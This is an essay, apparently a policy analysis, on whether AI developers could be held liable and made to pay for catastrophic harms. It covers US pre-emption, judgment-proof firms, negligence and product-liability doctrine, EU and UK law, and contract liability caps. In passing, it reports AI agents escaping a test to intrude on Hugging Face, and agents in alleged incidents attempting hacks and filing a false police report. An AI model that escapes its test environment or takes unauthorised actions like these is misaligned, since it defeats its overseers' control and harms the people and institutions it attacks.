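State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Most have nothing to do with catastrophes, but the number helps explain why developers want a single national law. Tort law also varies from state to state. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to disagree about a developer's responsibility for misuse, as they have about gun makers' responsibility for mass shootings.

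Bills in Congress differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims in federal court. That would settle whether software counts as a product, an issue on which courts have mostly sided with software companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026) offers states a similar model bill that treats frontier developers as manufacturers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish specified information about their models. Because it focuses on professional advice, it matters less for catastrophes than for everyday mistakes.

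Pre-emption, by which federal law overrides state law, could matter more than any of these bills. In 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI rules without replacing them with a federal law, and President Trump later signed an executive order meant to curtail them. Congress can abolish a victim's right to sue under state tort law by passing a statute, which an executive order cannot do by itself. Anthropic's framework would allow pre-emption only alongside a rigorous federal regime, and only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risk. According to Parekh, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can add to.

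Even narrow pre-emption can end lawsuits if Congress words it badly. Cimino defended narrow pre-emption by citing federal rules for nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, but the Supreme Court has treated tort claims differently in those two fields. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks most state claims that the device was unsafe.

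A federal law that preserved only common-law claims could block Weil's plan without granting developers any immunity, because he expects legislatures to create most of the liability he wants. Such a law would leave today's negligence suits alone but might override a state statute that imposed strict liability, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). Anthropic's June framework would preserve state claims under both common law and statutes, but Cimino's defense of the October draft mentioned only common law when it discussed liability.

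Congress is unlikely to settle this quickly. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but any bill will need the president's signature.

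## Whether developers could pay for a catastrophe

People who sue a developer can collect only what it is able to pay. Shavell's 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* shows how this limit weakens a firm's incentive to take care. A firm with assets A that causes a larger loss L will pay only A. It therefore chooses the spending on care, x, that minimizes x + p(x)A, where p(x) is the probability of the loss. The socially optimal spending minimizes x + p(x)L. The firm takes too little care because it acts as if the worst possible harm were no larger than its own assets.

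Suppose a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $200 billion loss from 2% to 1%. Society gains $2 billion in expected loss avoided, twice what the precaution costs. But a firm with $20 billion can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution saves it $0.2 billion and it declines. Richer firms save more:

| Firm's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence |
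|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $150 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| $200 billion or more | $2 billion | $4 billion |

Under strict liability, the firm buys the precaution only if it has more than $100 billion. Under negligence, $50 billion is enough if courts would treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, because buying the precaution then removes the firm's entire 2% chance of having to pay.

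A strictly liable firm may have reason to take a precaution even if it couldn't cover the entire loss. If the precaution's benefit to society is twice its cost, the firm will take it only if its assets are at least half the loss. If the benefit is 20 times the cost, assets of a twentieth of the loss are enough. Even the $20 billion firm would pay $100 million for the same reduction in risk. Judgment-proof firms therefore skip the expensive precautions, such as delaying a release for months or abandoning a model.

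Trout notes that care costs slightly less for a firm that might go bankrupt, because some of the money it spends on safety would otherwise have gone to victims. Shavell thought this effect mattered little when accidents are unlikely, and in the example it lowers the strict-liability threshold only from $100 billion to $99 billion.

### Who could pay $20 billion

Trout asked which developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that any one company can insure against. At $10 million per life, that would cover 2,000 deaths. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in assets. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, with revenues of about $30 million and $100 million a year, probably could not. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they would have needed new money from investors who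 might have been trying to withdraw. Trout thought Elon Musk's xAI was in a better position, partly because Musk had a personal fortune of about $374 billion.

Those figures are badly out of date. The newer valuations below come from Combs' *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026), CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). xAI has since become part of SpaceX.

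| Developer | Valuation in Trout's test | Latest valuation | Cash held or raised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $60 billion | $1.5 trillion (November) | $122 billion held in June, plus part or all of an $81 billion share sale |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $852 billion (March) | $122 billion raised by March |
| xAI | $80 billion | $1.77 trillion for all of SpaceX (June) | $75 billion raised by SpaceX in June |

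Anthropic's finances are the easiest to check, because it had to publish a prospectus before its initial public offering (IPO). It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into its shares. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

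The IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic may not have received all of this, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that existing shareholders were also selling shares and would keep the proceeds. Anthropic may therefore have had up to about $200 billion after the IPO, minus whatever it had spent since June.

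So Anthropic could pay $20 billion from cash. The news site Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion, and if OpenAI still has much of that money, it probably could pay too. But OpenAI has not published full accounts, and Parekh does not expect its IPO until next year. The two developers Trout was unsure about now look able to pass the test, though a small start-up would still fail it.

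But a $20 billion loss is at the low end of what people fear from AI. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no single firm could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe, and cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. With $200 billion in cash, Anthropic could on paper pay for another Katrina, but another pandemic would cost 80 times that amount and more than ten times the company's value at its IPO.

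### Why market value is not money for victims

Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is an estimate of what the company's future profits are worth, not a fund that victims could draw on. Investors can revise that estimate within hours. CBS News reports that on the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares rose as high as $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and then fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon. Even though nothing had gone wrong, the fall erased more than $300 billion, which is more than the loss in the example.

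To turn market value into cash, a developer has to borrow or sell new shares. After a catastrophe, it would be trying to do this while customers left and governments considered banning its models. Suppose it owes victims $200 billion and has spent its cash. Investors may provide the money in return for a large stake if they think the business will still be worth $500 billion, but nobody will spend $200 billion to rescue a business they expect to be worth $150 billion. Rivals might not be able to help either, since a disaster that discredits one frontier model could lower the value of every frontier developer. The developer can't count on insurance either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

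Victims can sometimes collect part of a company's market value by taking shares. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because of its wildfire liability, and its settlement promised victims $13.5 billion, half of it in stock. That stock had value because Californians still needed electricity. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival much more easily, and after a bad enough disaster they might not want the product from anyone.

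### How assets stay out of reach

Victims may be unable to collect even from assets that keep their value. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they have invested in a company, but they generally don't owe its debts. Musk's fortune is therefore less reassuring than Trout suggests, because xAI's victims generally couldn't force him to pay them, although he could choose to.

Limited liability also protects a parent company from its subsidiaries' debts. Courts make exceptions, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but usually only when the owner has abused the separation between the companies. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary, though it can be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself. A large technology company could try to protect its assets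 by training its riskiest models in a subsidiary with little money. That protection would be hard to keep if the parent also ran the data centers and put the models in its own products, because victims could then sue the parent for its own actions.

A company's structure may also make it harder to know whom to sue. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, contrasts OpenAI, which is made up of several entities, with Anthropic, which it describes as a single corporate entity. Someone suing OpenAI may have to find out which of its companies trained the model, which one released it and which one has the money.

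Creditors have first claim on assets that a developer has pledged as collateral, and victims have no claim on equipment that it rents. Tully reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026. Much of the hardware it uses belongs to other companies. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one company, set up to hold assets, that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt. People with a judgment against Anthropic could not simply seize those chips.

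In bankruptcy, ordinary unsecured creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims. This group usually includes tort victims and suppliers. Anthropic has seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which it can't cancel, according to Tully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Most of this is payment for future services, so it isn't yet ordinary debt. But if Anthropic went bankrupt and abandoned the contracts, the suppliers could claim for their losses. Suppose it had $200 billion left, victims had won $200 billion, and the suppliers were still owed $200 billion after renting the computers to someone else. The victims would get half of what the court had awarded them.

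The cash may also be gone by the time anyone sues, so a developer that can pay for a large disaster today might not be able to in two years. Anthropic raised the money largely to pay for computing, and Williams warns that the company could struggle to meet its commitments if revenue grows more slowly.

Competing claims from suppliers hurt victims more than they weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If bankruptcy wipes out the shareholders, they lose the same amount whoever gets the money. Heavy borrowing does weaken the incentive, because the shareholders then have less of their own money at stake.

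Small developers don't need any of these protections. In the example, the $1 billion precaution would save a firm with $1 billion only $10 million. If the firm publishes its model's weights, other people can copy and modify them, and it can't take them back. The harm may come years later, after the firm has closed. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms took less care when they could not pay. If liability makes rich developers more cautious, some of the riskiest work may move to firms with little to lose.

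### The fear of losing future profits

Trout's main objection to the judgment-proof model is that it includes only a company's current assets. Companies also care about future profits, which a catastrophe could destroy even if nobody sued.

A valuable developer could lose more from damage to its business than from liability. Suppose the $200 billion disaster would drive away customers and cut the value of a $1.5 trillion developer by $500 billion, and that victims would also collect the full $200 billion. The shareholders would lose $700 billion. The precaution would save them an expected $7 billion, $5 billion by protecting the business and $2 billion by avoiding damages. The developer would therefore buy the $1 billion precaution even if it were immune from lawsuits.

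This is a good argument that rich developers have reasons to be careful, but it doesn't show that liability makes them careful. Liability adds the least incentive when the disaster destroys the business, because little is then left for victims to recover.

The market also punishes some harms much more than others. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers will stop buying a coding tool that deletes their files, but they have less reason to abandon one that helped a criminal attack a hospital. Many of the catastrophes feared from AI would mostly hurt outsiders. If a disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation, rivals would bear part of the loss, so the responsible developer would again have too little reason to prevent it.

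Future profits can even make a developer less careful, because it may need to beat its rivals to earn them. Suppose a precaution makes a ruinous accident one percentage point less likely, but delays the model long enough to make ruin by a competitor one percentage point more likely. The developer gains nothing from the precaution, although society is better off. Trout expects many start-ups to worry more about falling behind than about a rare accident. A start-up that is about to run out of money also has few future profits to protect, so this motive for care is weakest in many of the firms least able to pay damages.

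Developers may also care about things other than money. Anthropic tells investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests with those of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the duty doesn't give victims another way to collect.

### How much of the problem is inability to pay

Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main thing keeping developers from taking enough care. This was a surprise, since Trout's earlier work had treated judgment-proofness as the main problem. Trout now gives at least as much weight to competition, overconfident founders and the difficulty of profiting from safety research that rivals can copy. As evidence, Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing a model. Trout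 also doubts that Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would act much differently if their companies always had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

Neither argument is decisive. A developer might rush its tests because it is racing or because it could never pay for the worst outcome, and the reports don't show which. The thought experiment relies on a guess about two people, and a company with $80 billion set aside still couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

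The choice of $20 billion also limits what Trout's test can show, though it suits the aim of finding out what insurance could improve. If a developer with $200 billion might cause a $16 trillion loss, another $20 billion of cover would barely change its incentives, even though it would be unable to pay nearly 99% of the damages.

Weil and Friedman address losses of that size. Weil wants punitive damages for near-misses because nobody could pay for the largest catastrophes after they happened, while Friedman would have the rest of the industry cover what the responsible firm could not. Friedman also blames competition for weak safety, so the disagreement with Trout is about emphasis. On the current figures, Trout is right that inability to pay is not the main problem when a large developer faces a loss in the tens of billions, but Weil and Friedman are right to worry about it when losses reach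 the trillions, or when a small developer faces a much smaller loss.

How much a developer's inability to pay matters therefore depends on how likely the largest disasters are. Suppose a developer that can pay up to $200 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $16 trillion one. The expected harm is $16.5 billion, and the developer would bear $0.7 billion of it, or about 4%. If the chance of the larger loss were one in a million, the developer would bear about 97%. Experts' estimates of these probabilities differ by at least a factor of 1,000.

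The developers' behavior could provide better evidence than either estimate. If inability to pay is the main problem, Google should spend more on preventing rare disasters than a start-up whose models are equally dangerous, and Anthropic should have become more careful as it grew rich. If competition is the main problem, a developer's wealth should make little difference to its spending on prevention. The comparison would be messy because the models and the laws have changed along with the companies' finances. It would also require developers to publish what they spend on preventing catastrophes separately from what they spend on making their products reliable. OpenAI's prospectus should at least show how much cash and debt the company has, and may show which companies in the group hold them.

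## Whether anyone could sue and win

A rich developer has reason to fear a lawsuit only if the plaintiff could win. For most catastrophic harms in the United States, the claim would be negligence, which Ramakrishnan describes as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm of a kind courts compensate.

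A plaintiff has to win on all four. With a 70% chance on each, that happens only 24% of the time if the chances are independent. In the running example, a developer that skips the $50 million precaution expects to pay $200 million if victims always win, but $48 million if they win 24% of the time, which makes skipping the precaution slightly cheaper than taking it.

### Duty and damage

Duty is easy to establish when people are physically hurt. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American law imposes a general duty of care toward everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk of physical injury, and narrower duties for other kinds of injury. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer that Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, starts from the same principles, whether a model inflicts large-scale harm itself or people use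 it to do so. Hyperdimensional points out that no statute exempts software, and Section 230 covers only what users post.

People who lose only money have a much harder time winning. In 2015 a gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of Los Angeles residents from their homes, and local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost as a result. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. Courts usually compensate economic losses only when the plaintiff also suffered physical harm or had a special relationship with the defendant, because these losses spread from one business to the next with no obvious stopping point.

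Ramakrishnan thinks this rule leaves a "remedial black-hole problem" for AI. If a company's human salesman defrauds a customer, the customer can sue the salesman and usually the company. If a careless developer's AI sales agent does the same thing, there is no salesman to sue, and the developer had no duty to protect the customer from purely economic loss. He wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or crime if a person did it. That would cover fraud and hacking but do little for bystanders whose losses come from an honest mistake.

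### Breach and causation

To show breach, a plaintiff needs evidence of what the developer did wrong, and most of that evidence is inside the company. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing that the model had clearly malfunctioned. Courts already allow a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, because that doesn't normally happen unless somebody has been careless. He doesn't think the existing rule would defeat many such claims, since a plaintiff with an egregious case will probably find evidence of carelessness anyway. The rule mainly makes suing more expensive and settlements smaller. The expense should matter less after a catastrophe, because lawyers will spend millions of dollars on a case that could win billions.

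Causation is harder to prove. The plaintiff first has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the model gave an attacker instructions that were also in a library book, the developer will argue that the model made no difference. Outside researchers who test what models can do could supply some of the missing evidence. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests giving such researchers legal protection.

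If a criminal used the model to cause the harm, the plaintiff also has to show that the crime doesn't relieve the developer of liability. Courts have gone both ways on this question. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the makers of the fertilizer used in the Oklahoma City bombing, holding that the bomber's crime was the legal cause of the deaths. In 2003 a federal judge in New York let victims of the September 11 attacks sue airlines and Boeing, because hijackers crashing a plane was a foreseeable result of poor security. The usual way to reconcile such cases is to ask whether the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of that kind of crime. Frontier developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and publish the results, so they would struggle to argue that such crimes were unforeseeable.

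OpenAI is making a version of this argument about a much smaller crime. It has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*), and that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also raised a free-speech defense, which one victim's widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

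Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 California law that stops defendants, including AI developers, from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove their case.

### Whether a model is a product

If a court treats the model as a product, a plaintiff can also bring product liability claims, some of which don't require proof of carelessness. Traditionally, the test for a product was whether it was tangible. An essay in Lawfare argues that both this test and the old distinction between products and services work badly for AI.

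The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, treating the company's app as a product (Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*). When the RAND primer came out in 2024, there was no ruling it could cite that went this far. But Ramakrishnan (2026) says that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and state courts have final authority over state tort law.

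I expect the answer to matter less for catastrophes than the attention it gets suggests. Product liability generally covers things that a company sells or distributes commercially. As Ramakrishnan notes, it would not cover many harms from models that are stolen, used internally or given away. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, so there was no sale.

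### Three disasters

Suppose criminals use a hosted model to write the code that shuts down a regional power grid for a week. The families of patients who died when their equipment lost power would have the most promising of the three claims. The developer ran the model on its own computers, so it probably has logs of what the attackers asked for and received. The deaths are physical harm, and developers know that people try to use models for hacking. If the families lost, it would probably be on causation, because skilled attackers might have shut down the grid without the model.

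A court might also narrow the developer's duty of care because there were so many victims. After the 1977 New York blackout, a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase sued Con Edison. New York's highest court rejected the claim in 1985, even though earlier litigation had established that the company was grossly negligent. The landlord, not the tenant, was Con Edison's customer for the stairway lighting, and the judges wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits. An AI developer usually has no contract with the victims of a blackout either.

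Even successful lawsuits would not recover most of the loss. Suppose a blackout costs $10 billion, of which $1 billion is deaths, injuries and ruined equipment and the rest is lost business. If everyone with a physical loss won, the developer would owe $1 billion. A developer facing a 2% chance of this disaster would then expect to pay $20 million in damages, so it would not spend $50 million on a precaution to prevent it.

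Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and someone removes the safeguards and uses the model to make a pathogen that causes a pandemic. Millions of people have suffered physical harm, so the limits on recovering purely economic losses are less of an obstacle. But the model ran on a private computer, so the developer has no logs. Investigators may never find the person responsible or even establish where the pathogen came from, as scientists still haven't agreed on the origin of COVID-19. Even proof that someone engineered the pathogen wouldn't show which model helped, or whether any did.

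Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell whose pills had caused which injury. The approach worked because the pills were interchangeable and DES was known to have caused the injuries. Open models differ in what they can do, and the plaintiffs here also couldn't show that a model had caused their harm. The claim would probably fail on factual causation, however careless the release had been.

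In the third disaster, thousands of companies use AI agents to buy supplies and manage cash. One agent cancels an order, others react, and within an hour payments have stopped across an industry. Each developer can say that its agent behaved sensibly. Removing any one agent might have changed nothing, and courts generally don't hold a defendant liable for a trivial contribution to a harm with many causes. Because the losses are mostly economic, the claim would probably fail on duty before a court even considered causation. Contracts may also prevent many of the businesses from suing.

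### Harms that leave nobody to sue

The three cases at least have identifiable victims, but election interference often doesn't. People not yet born are in an even weaker position than misled voters. In 1991 New York's highest court rejected a claim by the granddaughter of a woman who had taken the drug DES, because it wanted to confine liability to people who were exposed to the drug themselves. A developer would therefore pay nothing to most victims of a disaster that leaves the next several generations poorer.

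A lawsuit can fail because of who the defendant is. Missouri sued China over COVID-19, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that sovereign immunity barred most of the case, including the claims that China had let the virus spread. The court let Missouri pursue a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment, and in 2025 Missouri won a default judgment of about $24 billion on it. China did not appear in court and rejected the judgment.

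Private companies abroad don't have that immunity, but suing them is still difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. A patient who gets bad advice can probably sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

American public bodies are also protected from some lawsuits. In 2005 a jury found that the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which had disregarded warnings about the World Trade Center's parking garage, was 68% responsible for the 1993 bombing there. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011, ruling that the agency was immune because its security decisions were a governmental function. A developer that builds a system to the military's specifications may be able to share the federal government's protection.

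No liability rule can make a developer pay for a disaster that destroys the courts or kills everyone who would have sued, so any deterrent has to come from payments the developer makes beforehand.

### What courts have decided so far

The pending cases mostly concern individual deaths and consumer deception. In *Garcia*, the court ruled only that the claims could proceed, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle that case and four related ones. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the boy's death.

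Other rulings have decided where and when cases will be heard. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. A separate state case concerns his mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

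Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, but their claims are so far only allegations. The main one is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

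A state suing under consumer-protection law has an easier case than a bereaved family, because it can generally win by proving deception without showing that the deception caused a death. This approach won $942 million from Meta. But a penalty for misleading customers doesn't grow with the size of a catastrophe, and a developer that was frank about the danger might avoid the penalty.

California's suit, filed in mid-November, is closer to catastrophic risk. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. In the press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says that the public should not have to bear "the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports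 that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations.

California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as clean water or passable roads, and a government can sue over one on behalf of people whose individual losses are too small or scattered to justify a case. California courts have used the doctrine to make paint companies pay toward removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend it to opioid sales. If California wins, it will have partly solved the problem of diffuse harm, at least in its own courts.

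On November 12, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents acted without human control in a series of incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A day later, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

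The nonprofits have to show that they themselves lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, and such suits often fail on this requirement. California's high court made it easier to meet in 2023 by counting money an organization spends to counter a threat to its mission. But private plaintiffs can't win damages under this statute. A victory would stop the companies' conduct rather than make them pay, so it would work more like a regulator's ban than the incentive Weil has in mind.

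### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Victims don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can often sue its importer or authorized representative.

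The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal made by the European Commission in 2022, would have helped people bringing fault-based claims by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own law.

The surviving directive is generous to injured consumers and offers businesses nothing. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. In the blackout, it would make this difference:

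| Victim | US negligence claim | EU product claim |
|---|---|---|
| Patient whose ventilator stopped | Possible | Possible |
| Household whose appliances burned out | Possible | Possible |
| Utility with ruined transformers | Possible | None |
| Shop that lost a week's sales | Usually barred | None |

Even the possible EU claims require a defect, and it isn't obvious that a model is defective because it helped a skilled criminal. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption covers a hobbyist who publishes a model, but it may not cover a large company that gives away weights to promote its other products. The pandemic's victims would have to win the argument that such a release was commercial, and they would still need to identify the model the criminal used.

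The United Kingdom has kept the older European approach. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether the Act covers downloaded software. In 2025, the Law Commission announced a review of the law. English negligence law treats economic loss much as American law does. In a 1973 case, a contractor cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on that batch, but not for the lost profit on batches it couldn't start.

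### What a ruling would settle

In deciding the Florida State motions, the court could rule on whether a chatbot's developer owes anything to the victims of a user's crime, which is the main legal question in the power-grid case. But a federal judge applying Florida law can only predict how the Florida Supreme Court would rule, and courts in the other 49 states could disagree. An appellate ruling in the coordinated California cases would carry more weight because many developers are based in California.

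The American Law Institute may bring some consistency. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor, among those drafting the institute's project on the subject. If the project backs Ramakrishnan's ideas, judges could adopt a duty covering economic loss from rogue agents, or let plaintiffs reach a jury by proving a malfunction. Neither change would help the victims of a pandemic identify whose model had helped to cause it.

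## How contract terms shift losses away from developers

Before people or companies can use a frontier model, they must accept terms that limit what they can recover from the developer if it goes wrong, often to a small fraction of the loss. Someone who isn't a customer, such as a patient hurt in a blackout that the model helped to cause, has probably never agreed to any terms with the developer.

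### What customers agree to

The big developers' terms are very similar. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for businesses, both provide the service "as is", so neither company promises that its model is accurate or fit for the customer's purpose. Both exclude liability for indirect losses, such as the profits a business misses while its systems are down. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also exclude liability for direct losses, as far as the law allows. In its May 2025 agreement for businesses, OpenAI promises only that the service will work materially as its documentation describes.

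The terms then cap what the customer can still claim. Most also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues. The table includes the May 2024 version of Google's general terms of service.

| Terms | Cap on the developer's liability | Where disputes go | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer (January 2026) | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Arbitration, no class actions | Claims over a business's use or breach of the terms |
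| Anthropic, consumer (October 2025) | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | San Francisco courts | Claims over anyone's use |
| Google, general (May 2024) | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is more | California courts | Claims over a business's unlawful use or breach of the terms |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct | Arbitration, no class actions | Claims over the customer's applications, inputs, outputs or breach of the terms |
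| Anthropic, business (June 2025) | 12 months' fees | Arbitration, no class actions | Claims over the customer's inputs or prohibited uses |

OpenAI has since replaced its business agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the new agreement to January 1, 2026, and its summary of *OpenAI Business Terms* lists the same cap and arbitration requirement. The June 2025 date comes from the site's page on *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

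Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker, whose award binds the two sides but sets no precedent. Individuals can opt out of OpenAI's clause, but only within 30 days of opening an account or of a change to the clause. The ban on class actions makes the cap more effective. Suppose a fault gives each of 100 million free users a $100 claim. Their losses total $10 billion, but hardly anyone will go to arbitration alone over $100.

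Open-weight models come with even less protection. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT License, a standard open-source license that disclaims all warranties and liability. Meta's April 2025 license for Llama 4 excludes liability for lost profits and indirect damages, and requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims over their use or distribution of the model.

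### A $40 million error

Suppose a manufacturer pays $120,000 a year for a model that manages its orders, and an error by the model costs the manufacturer $40 million. If the contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, the manufacturer can recover at most $120,000, or 0.3% of its loss. If the whole loss is profit from missed sales, a clause excluding indirect losses may leave it with nothing.

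The cap also gives the developer less reason to pay for prevention. If a $50,000 fix would cut the chance of this error from 1% to 0.5%, it would reduce the expected loss by $200,000 but the developer's expected damages by only $600. The developer may still make the fix to keep its customers.

Developers accept much more liability for copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to cover business customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, and neither applies its cap to that promise. If the manufacturer used the model to write a brochure and a copyright owner won $40 million over it, the developer could owe the full amount. Both companies attach conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, a customer loses the protection if it should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored the safety features or modified the output.

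### Who is bound

A contract generally binds only the people who accept it. Job applicants are suing the hiring software company Workday for discrimination, although they had no part in its contracts with employers. A federal judge let the case proceed in July 2024, according to National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025).

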